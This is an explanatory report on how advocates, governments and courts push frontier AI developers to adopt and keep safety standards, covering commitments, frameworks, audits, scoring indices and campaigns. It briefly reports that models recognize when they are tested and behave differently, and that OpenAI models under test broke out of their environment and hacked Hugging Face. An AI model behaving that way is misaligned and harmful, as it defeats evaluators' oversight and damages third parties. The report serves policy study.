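# Getting AI companies to follow safety standards: advocacy and enforcement

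## What AI safety standards are and how they can bind a company

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement on how a company tests, secures, releases or monitors an AI system. A company can set its own standards, or a government or outside body can set them for it. This report covers standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and for the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California, New York and Illinois set the legal threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, and California and Illinois place extra duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Since 2023, advocates, employees, legislators and prosecutors have tried to make these companies adopt safety standards and keep to them. The resulting standards range from little more than a sentence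 in a press release to rules that let a government take a product off the market.

### What a developer does before release

A developer trains a model on a very large body of data, then refines it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Before release, and often during training, the developer also tests the model for dangerous abilities. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, describes two common methods. Evaluations are systematic tests of what a model can do. Evaluations of cyberattack ability are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to get past a security defense or find hidden information. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and look for ways to misuse the model or break its safeguards. Neither method can prove that a model is safe, because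 red teams miss flaws and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

The developer then decides what the results call for. It may filter requests and answers, vet users, or release the model to a small group first. The rules for these decisions are usually in a frontier safety framework, a company's published plan for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR examined, tracks three categories, including cybersecurity, and has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI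 commits not to deploy such a model until it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development.

Developers release a model with a system card, also called a model card, that describes the tests they ran, the limits they found and the safeguards they applied. Some tests are third-party evaluations, which are run by people who do not work for the company that built the model, with or without the company's help. METR's list of its evaluations, *Featured Research*, describes its June 2026 work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a partnership and its work a year earlier on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as done without company involvement.

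An audit goes further than an evaluation because it checks whether a company has done what its framework or the law requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. For example, an evaluator with access to a model can test how good it is at breaking into a network. An auditor would also check whether the company ran the cyberattack test its framework describes, whether it tested the version it later shipped, and who signed off on the result.

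Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general has called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as the L.A. Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A rule that applied only just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

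An audit proves less the more the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers complied with their own frameworks, and no standardized external audits.

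### Five degrees of bindingness

The same requirement, such as testing a model for cyberattack ability before releasing it, can bind a company more or less tightly depending on who wrote it, who checks compliance, and what happens if the company breaks it.

In its loosest form, a standard is a voluntary commitment. The company tells a government or the public that it will run the test, in wording it chose itself or agreed with the officials who asked. Journalists and researchers may check whether it kept its word, but nobody has a duty to, and the law attaches no penalty of its own to a breach. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which is roughly what one would expect when the main risk is embarrassment.

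A company's published safety framework is firmer because it can specify when the test takes place and what must follow a bad result. But each company writes its own, and the contents vary. Based on the descriptions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eleven of the twelve frameworks name cyberattacks, cyber weapons or malware among the risks they cover. Only nine address when or how often to run evaluations, and nine contain conditions for holding back a release. The company's own staff and board check compliance, sometimes with outsiders they invite. A breach again harms the company's reputation, but a company that expects to breach its framework can rewrite it first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

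The law can still apply to promises and frameworks, because a misleading statement about safety can count as a deceptive business practice even without an AI law. California's attorney general makes that argument in a suit he filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A law can also make a company's own rule binding. California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The company still writes the cyber test, but the state's attorney general can now go to court if the company skips it. Stelling and colleagues put the fine at up to $1 million for each violation. One drawback of such a law is that the more precisely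 a company describes its test, the easier it becomes to show that the company failed to run it. A framework under which the developer "may consider" testing "as appropriate" is hard to enforce, and Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most of the frameworks they read.

When the state sets a safety standard, the company no longer writes it. In a pure case, a regulator would specify the attack exercises, set the score above which a developer may not release the model, and send its own inspectors or approved auditors to check. A company that broke the rules could be fined or lose the right to sell the model. Aviation and nuclear power have explicit numerical risk limits, but frontier safety frameworks typically do not, as Bengio and colleagues note. The European Union has adopted part of this approach, with legal duties backed by fines and a voluntary code that explains how to meet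 those duties. Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but they choose the measure and the numbers.

Governments bind a company most tightly when they have the power to stop a model, which the United States used in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, partly with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. On June 12, it received an order under export control law to cut off all foreign nationals, in any country, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. It could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic believed the government had learned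 of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration and thought the flaws exposed were minor and could also be found by other public models.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland of Bloomberg report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The commerce secretary wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what had changed technically, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

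In this case the government wrote the requirement in a private letter and also judged whether Anthropic had met it. Defying an export control can bring civil and criminal penalties, but Anthropic lost two products for more than two weeks without defying anything. The order was powerful but almost entirely unpredictable, because no published standard specified what level of resistance to misuse would be enough. Ghaffary and Eastland also report that lawyers still question whether export controls can govern access to a model at all. A government can therefore have the power to stop a model without having a published standard, and advocates who want companies to follow known rules have reason to want both.

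### When complying is the cheaper choice

A simple condition from the economics of deterrence helps in comparing these arrangements. A company that weighs only costs complies when

p × F + r > c

Here p is the chance that someone catches the breach and a penalty follows, F is the penalty, r is the loss of reputation and business the company expects from the breach, and c is the cost of complying. For a cyber test, c includes staff and computing time. If a bad result means weeks of work on safeguards while a competitor ships, c also includes the cost of that delay, which may well be the larger part.

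In an invented example, complying costs $20 million and p, the chance that a breach is caught and punished, is one half. If the penalty is $1 million, the expected fine is $500,000, and the company complies only if it also expects a breach to cost it more than $19.5 million in reputation and business. Better detection hardly helps, because even if every breach were caught and punished, the fine would be a twentieth of the cost of complying. If the penalty is $600 million, the expected fine is $300 million, and the company complies even if it expects no loss of reputation or business. Enforcement could also be much less reliable, since the expected fine exceeds the cost of complying whenever p is above one in thirty.

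The smaller penalty equals SB 53's maximum for a single violation, so the total fine would depend on how many violations a court found in one skipped test. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the company had a 50% chance of being caught, a court would have to find more than 40 violations for the expected fines alone to exceed the $20 million.

The condition leaves out a good deal, including that people who run AI companies also act from conviction. Several developers published frameworks from September 2023 onward, before any law required it. This is weak evidence of conviction, since a company might do the same to reassure customers or head off regulation. Conviction can also make managers less willing to follow standards, if they believe the world is safer with their own company in the lead.

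Courts can also make a company pay, or issue an injunction ordering it to change what it does. In its suit against OpenAI, California asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, the state would have to prove 8,000 violations against one defendant to reach $20 million. It also wants injunctions, and it wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. A company can't treat an injunction as a cost of business, as it can a fine. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

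### The means open to advocates

Most advocates have no power to fine anyone. They can work on r directly, and on p and F through the state.

Public scoring is the most systematic way to work on r. SaferAI, the organization behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54 percent. That number is probably more useful to an advocate, because it undercuts the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical. Stelling and colleagues point to research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. However, the scores measure documents, so a company can improve its score without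 changing what it does.

A campaign against one company concentrates the same pressure on it. The public can follow open letters, protests and press coverage about one broken promise more easily than a ranking of twelve frameworks, and the company has reason to fear falling behind rivals that the campaign doesn't target.

Pressure can also come from people the company needs. Employees can object internally, go public or leave, and they know things that outsiders do not, so they can raise p as well as r. Shareholders can question management or sell. Customers, the largest of which are governments and regulated industries, can demand proof of safety before they buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. They also see a role for insurers. Some insurers now exclude AI-related harms altogether and would need the kind of evidence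 an audit produces before covering them.

Complaints to prosecutors are meant to raise the chance that a violation is caught. A complaint costs little to file and may alert an attorney general to a case the office would otherwise have missed, provided the office has people who can understand it. In 2025, California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

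Lobbying for a law can change F, p and who writes the rule at once. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 (2025) lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, as the bill's "source", meaning that they brought the bill forward. Lobbying takes longer than an open letter and can end with nothing, or with a weaker rule than its backers wanted. A year before SB 53, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties directly on developers.

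## Promises made to governments: the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

The first safety standards that frontier developers accepted from the US government were voluntary. In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024, after it launched Apple Intelligence. The text was three pages long, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which later assessed how far the companies had kept to it. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

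Two of the commitments concerned safety. The companies would red-team their models with their own staff and outside experts, and share information about dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards with governments and one another. Two more concerned security. The companies would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy of the model, and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four concerned public trust. The companies would mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly what their models could and could not do, support research on harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

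The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company had no obligations for a new model that fell just short of the best. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so companies well behind the leaders had obligations too.

The White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it set up no way to monitor whether they kept their commitments. In the deterrence condition above, F was zero, so a company that broke a commitment could lose only r, its reputation, and only if somebody noticed. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but he did not undo the commitments.

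### From eight promises to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the White House text. They gave each of the 16 companies a one or a zero on each indicator, based on whether public documents showed that the company had done what the phrase describes. They accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

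The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring method works. It calls for "an appropriately secure environment", a "robust insider threat detection program" and access only for people whose job requires it, and the researchers treated these as three indicators. Anthropic met two of the three, for a score of 67 percent. It earned the first point by describing its security controls, some of which need two people to act together, and the second because its safety framework mentions an insider risk program. It missed the third because the framework discusses tools for managing access but does not specifically state that Anthropic restricts access to the weights. Amazon scored 33 percent. It had described how it secures weights on its cloud service, but the researchers found nothing about insider threats specific to its Nova models and no evidence that only the necessary staff had access.

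The companies scored lower on the security of model weights. The average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, including Meta, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere. The paper's headline figures count Palantir among the zeros, but its detailed scores give Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23 percent and leave ten companies at zero. Either way, the researchers found less evidence for this commitment than for any other.

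The companies averaged about 53 percent across all 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The top six were all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

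The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed that September, averaging 69 percent compared with 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. If they are right, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them sell those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a recognized arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

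### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company had kept that part of its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything, so a company could run an excellent insider threat program and say nothing about it, and its security staff might well prefer that. Adobe red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but got a zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks the exercises covered.

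However, secrecy is a weaker excuse than it seems. At least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so companies must be able to disclose some information without helping thieves.

A score of one can also be misleading. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking by default, which helped make it the highest-scoring commitment at 92 percent. The average among the eight companies that do make such models was 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

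The White House text did not define what would count as keeping a promise, so the companies could judge their own compliance. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a program that pays people who find security flaws, but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems.

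Seventeen months after the first companies signed, a research team that reviewed hundreds of documents could confirm about half of what the companies had promised. Nobody outside the companies can say whether they broke the other promises or kept them without saying so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what evidence would be enough to show compliance, fit each company's business (some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to guard), and require a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

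### Seoul adds a document and a deadline

The next set of promises matched part of that advice. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House text. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI.

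The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the White House list as "current best practices". It adds a promise by each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

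Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Tests show that its new model can do this, and the company adds filters, but its red team gets past them. Under the Seoul text, the company may not release the model, or keep developing it if it cannot fix the problem any other way. The White House commitments included no comparable promise.

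Several qualifications weaken the promise. The company sets its own risk thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk is below them. It may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society, and it need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments. Its approach "may evolve", provided it publishes the change and its reasons. The UK government announced that governments at the same summit had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, aiming to have proposals to discuss before the French summit, but the companies' deadline did not depend on that work.

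Even so, anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given date. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, set up a Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card on each signatory's policy. In a press release nine days after the French summit opened, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. That category covers companies that published a thin framework as well as those that published nothing.

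By the time *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* was published, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories, and twelve companies had published frameworks. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the signatories without one, including Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That leaves ten of the original 16 with a framework for severe risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

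It is hard to know how many of the ten companies would have published without Seoul. Several had started before the summit, so the governments were partly asking the rest of the industry to copy its leaders. Judging by the record, I think a visible task with a deadline worked better than the general duties in the White House text, but the two groups of companies differ, and there is no comparison group that made no promises. The Seoul text also gave critics specific commitments to quote, as they did when Google was late with a safety report.

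### What the published frameworks promise

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a poor framework. The December 2025 SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to measure the frameworks' quality. They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement. The overall scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice in managing risk.

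The 54 percent that a company could reach by adopting every leading practice of its peers is a fairer target, and it varies a good deal by subject:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

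The gap is widest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while parts of risk analysis may still need better science. Appointing a senior executive to be responsible for risk requires no research breakthrough, but the median score for it was zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

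All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. To apply a tolerance, a company would need to measure how dangerous its model has become and whether its safeguards are strong enough for that level of danger. The companies' thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but many of the frameworks that companies published to satisfy that text make this very difficult.

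Because the study scores documents, a company that tests carefully but promises little in writing on its lawyers' advice would score badly, and a company would score well for an excellent framework even if it ignored it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The scores are still useful for enforcement because they show what each company has promised, and a company can be held only to promises it has made.

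Phrases such as "may consider" have the same effect as making no promise. If a framework says "if a model reaches this threshold, we will not release it until it passes this test", and the company releases such a model untested, an outsider with the test results can prove that the company broke its rule. If the framework instead says "we may consider delaying release", the company can release the model on schedule without breaking the framework, whether its managers considered a delay or never discussed one. Even a full set of internal emails could not prove a breach, so the chance of a penalty, p, is zero however good the inspectors are.

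Several companies also measure their model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so their standard falls whenever a competitor lowers its own. Companies often promise to develop safeguards without specifying which ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain, but they conclude that the present frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at helping outsiders hold it to account.

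The Seoul commitments let a company change its approach but require it to publish its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had been weakened without explanation, which is one of the few actions that plausibly breach the commitments outright, though it too carries no penalty.

### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades more than documents. Its first AI Safety Index, published in November 2024, covered six companies, and the fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine. The institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety. In its short summary, it says it wants the index to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

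For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They used company documents, benchmark results and press reports up to June 3, 2026, plus answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

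The earlier grades in the table come from two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2025 grades are from the 2025 edition, and those for the following winter are from the comparison in the 2026 edition.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
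| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

The numbers use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0. One sentence of the 2026 edition lists OpenAI's latest grade as C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is a C by the index's boundaries.

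The letter grades exaggerate some of the changes. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the two latest editions, but its score was still higher than a year earlier. Of the seven companies with scores for both summers, six gained at most 0.26 points each, and the seventh, xAI, lost about half its score. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms, citing reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to generate sexual images of minors, and they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

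Small changes in score are hard to interpret because the test changed too. The 2026 edition added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel, so a company could lose a few tenths of a point without doing anything differently.

The choice of scale matters even more. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to judge safety frameworks. The institute's experts gave Anthropic's a B-, while SaferAI had given it 34 percent. Anthropic revised its framework between the two studies, which may explain part of the difference. But a B- suggests a decent effort and 34 percent a failure, and a company will naturally quote the one it prefers.

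The institute also depends on what companies disclose. It says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, a gap Wang and colleagues also encountered.

### Whether scoring moves companies

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer it, after showing little interest at first, and said this "shows that they care".

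The participation figures modestly support him. Five of eight companies answered for the winter 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine did in 2026. xAI stopped answering. Taking part is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its score a little just by filling in the form.

Scoring does seem able to get companies to disclose documents. Stanford researchers run an index of how transparent AI developers are. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted reports on their main models for the December 2025 edition, and that the researchers wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic. Outsiders can later check a report that a company writes for an index, but they can't tell from it whether the company trains or releases its models any differently.

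Better evidence would be a company saying it had changed a safety practice because of a score, but Tegmark did not name one to Axios. The institute's summary of the 2026 edition lists progress at several companies without attributing any of it to the index. Meta looks like the most promising case. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. But the institute also notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A company facing a fine has a reason to rewrite its framework whether or not anyone grades it, so Meta's rise isn't clear evidence that scoring works.

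Evidence from outside AI suggests a less direct effect. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an index that has scored telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. The researcher read the index's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. She found that the index gave social movements easily understood, newsworthy information. If she is right, a score helps people who are already pressing a company but may do little on its own.

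Critics of the AI Safety Index question the choice of graders. Axios notes that the institute that publishes the index has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, one of the three groups behind California's SB 53. These panelists know the subject well, but a company can dismiss their grades as an opponent's opinion, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

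Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes its approach of releasing model weights openly so that customers can adapt a model and add their own safety controls. The complaint has some merit for indicators such as protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. But it doesn't explain the missing framework, because Mistral promised one at Seoul and the Seoul text makes no exception for open models.

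A ranking can also make the top company look better than it is. One reviewer for the institute warned that companies present their product as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Anthropic can truthfully say it ranked first in the index, but no company scored above a C+.

The retreat from the promise to stop is the hardest evidence for supporters of scoring to explain. At Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. They did this while the institute was grading them twice a year. They might have retreated further without the grades, but the prospect of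 a lower one did not make them keep their most important promise.

Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its safety framework still received the best mark of the nine companies. The overall grade averages six areas, so good marks for transparency or whistleblower policy can make up for a broken promise. Advocates who want a company to face consequences for breaking a particular promise have to single it out.

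## Campaigns aimed at one company: Google's late safety report and OpenAI's restructuring

A campaign against one company tries to pressure it into correcting a single failing. Campaigners ask for one thing the company could clearly do and add publicity until it agrees. They usually start with private emails and move on to petitions, protests and open letters. A deadline helps because it sets the day on which silence counts as a refusal. A narrow demand is easier for the company to meet, and it lets reporters and supporters see whether the company has met it.

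The Midas Project, the monitoring group behind the Seoul tracker, borrowed this method from the animal welfare movement. Its founder had worked in animal advocacy, where groups exposed one food company after another until nearly all the large American ones promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Midas Project cited those promises as its model when it announced its first major campaign in 2024, and admitted in a footnote that nobody yet knew how many of them the companies would keep.

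The campaign targeted Cognition, a start-up then valued at $2 billion that makes Devin, an AI agent that browses the web and writes and runs code on its own. Cognition had published no safety policy and had not answered The Midas Project's emails. The Midas Project asked it to publish a policy based on evaluations, as most leading developers had done, but its announcement set no deadline. Supporters could sign a petition, post about the company, or email and call people whose opinion mattered to it.

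One reader of the announcement pointed out that Cognition seemed to build on other companies' models, so most of the danger lay with those models' developers. The founder largely agreed, but he wanted to win a small campaign before taking on some of the biggest companies in the world. Another reader doubted that shame would work on a company that sells to businesses, and thought AI companies feared losing staff and facing regulation more than they feared a bad image. The founder replied that animal groups had got catering firms to change, even though those firms also sell to businesses, because a hospital or university can take a large contract elsewhere.

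Cognition did publish an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), whose changelog dates the first version to September 4, 2024. But the policy sets rules for customers, and The Midas Project had asked how the company would test its own product. A start-up with business customers would probably need such a policy anyway, and no known statement links it to the campaign. Cognition was also not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared the following year. The policy is therefore the only visible sign that the campaign had an effect, and it may be a coincidence.

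### Google's missing model card

Google was a much larger target, and it had made promises that campaigners could quote. On March 25, 2025, it released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers and paying subscribers. In the company's announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Within days Google had opened it to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME, but it had not published a model card.

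*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three sets of promises that seemed to require a safety report. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google agreed to report on major releases more powerful than the best existing models, and to include its tests for dangerous capabilities. A voluntary G7 code from the same year called for public reports on what advanced systems can and cannot do. In Seoul, Google promised to be transparent about its risk assessments and to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in them.

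Google released the information in pieces over five months:

| Date in 2025 | What Google published or said |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Released the experimental model without a safety report |
| April 2 | Told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" |
| April 3 | Told TechCrunch there was no report because the release was experimental |
| April 16 | Published the first model card |
| April 28 | Added results on dangerous capabilities and mentioned outside testers, without naming them |
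| May 9 | Updated the card to cover a newer version of the model |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report |
| Late August | Named three outside testers and said when Britain's AI Security Institute got the model |

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out 22 days after the model and contained little about severe risks. It gave automated scores for things such as how often the model broke content rules, and listed as its main safety limitations that the model refused too many requests and could sound "preachy". The card stated that Google had run the evaluations in its Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests before the release or had a new policy of withholding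 the results (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

The missing results included an early warning about cyberattacks. Google's framework sets capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, and an alert threshold well below each one. The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. On one set of hacking tasks, it solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the model was still below every critical level, but that later models might reach the one for cyberattacks "in the foreseeable future", and it began testing more often. Publishing the report on time would probably not have stopped the release, but it would have told outsiders about the warning at least a month earlier.

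The two versions of the card also differ on when Google ran its tests. The April card said that evaluations, including those in the Frontier Safety Framework, took place "prior to release". The May card dropped that phrase and said that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made Google confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google's April 2 statement had mentioned two kinds of testing before release, neither of which was the framework evaluations. Google may have released the model before finishing those evaluations, but the documents don't prove it. That would be more serious than the late report, because Google had promised at Seoul to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it.

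The campaigners' case about the report's lateness was weaker than their slogans suggested, because the passages they quoted from the Seoul text set no deadline for a report on each model. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* so accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the promise on risk assessment. It alleges an explicit violation only in Google's refusal to tell reporters whether governments had tested the model. That charge is stronger, since even a company that used no outside testers could have kept the disclosure promise by saying so.

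### A protest, a letter and a partial answer

PauseAI, a movement that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, took up the case and called a protest for June 30 outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. It expected more than 100 people, which would make the protest its largest. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls a moratorium the "ultimate goal" but asks Google only to accept that a publicly accessible model is a deployed one, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and disclose which outside parties tested each model and when. People who would never support a moratorium could support these demands.

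OpenAI had also been late, publishing the safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4 by late August. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group chose Google because it was close by. British campaigners could gather outside its office and write to their own representatives.

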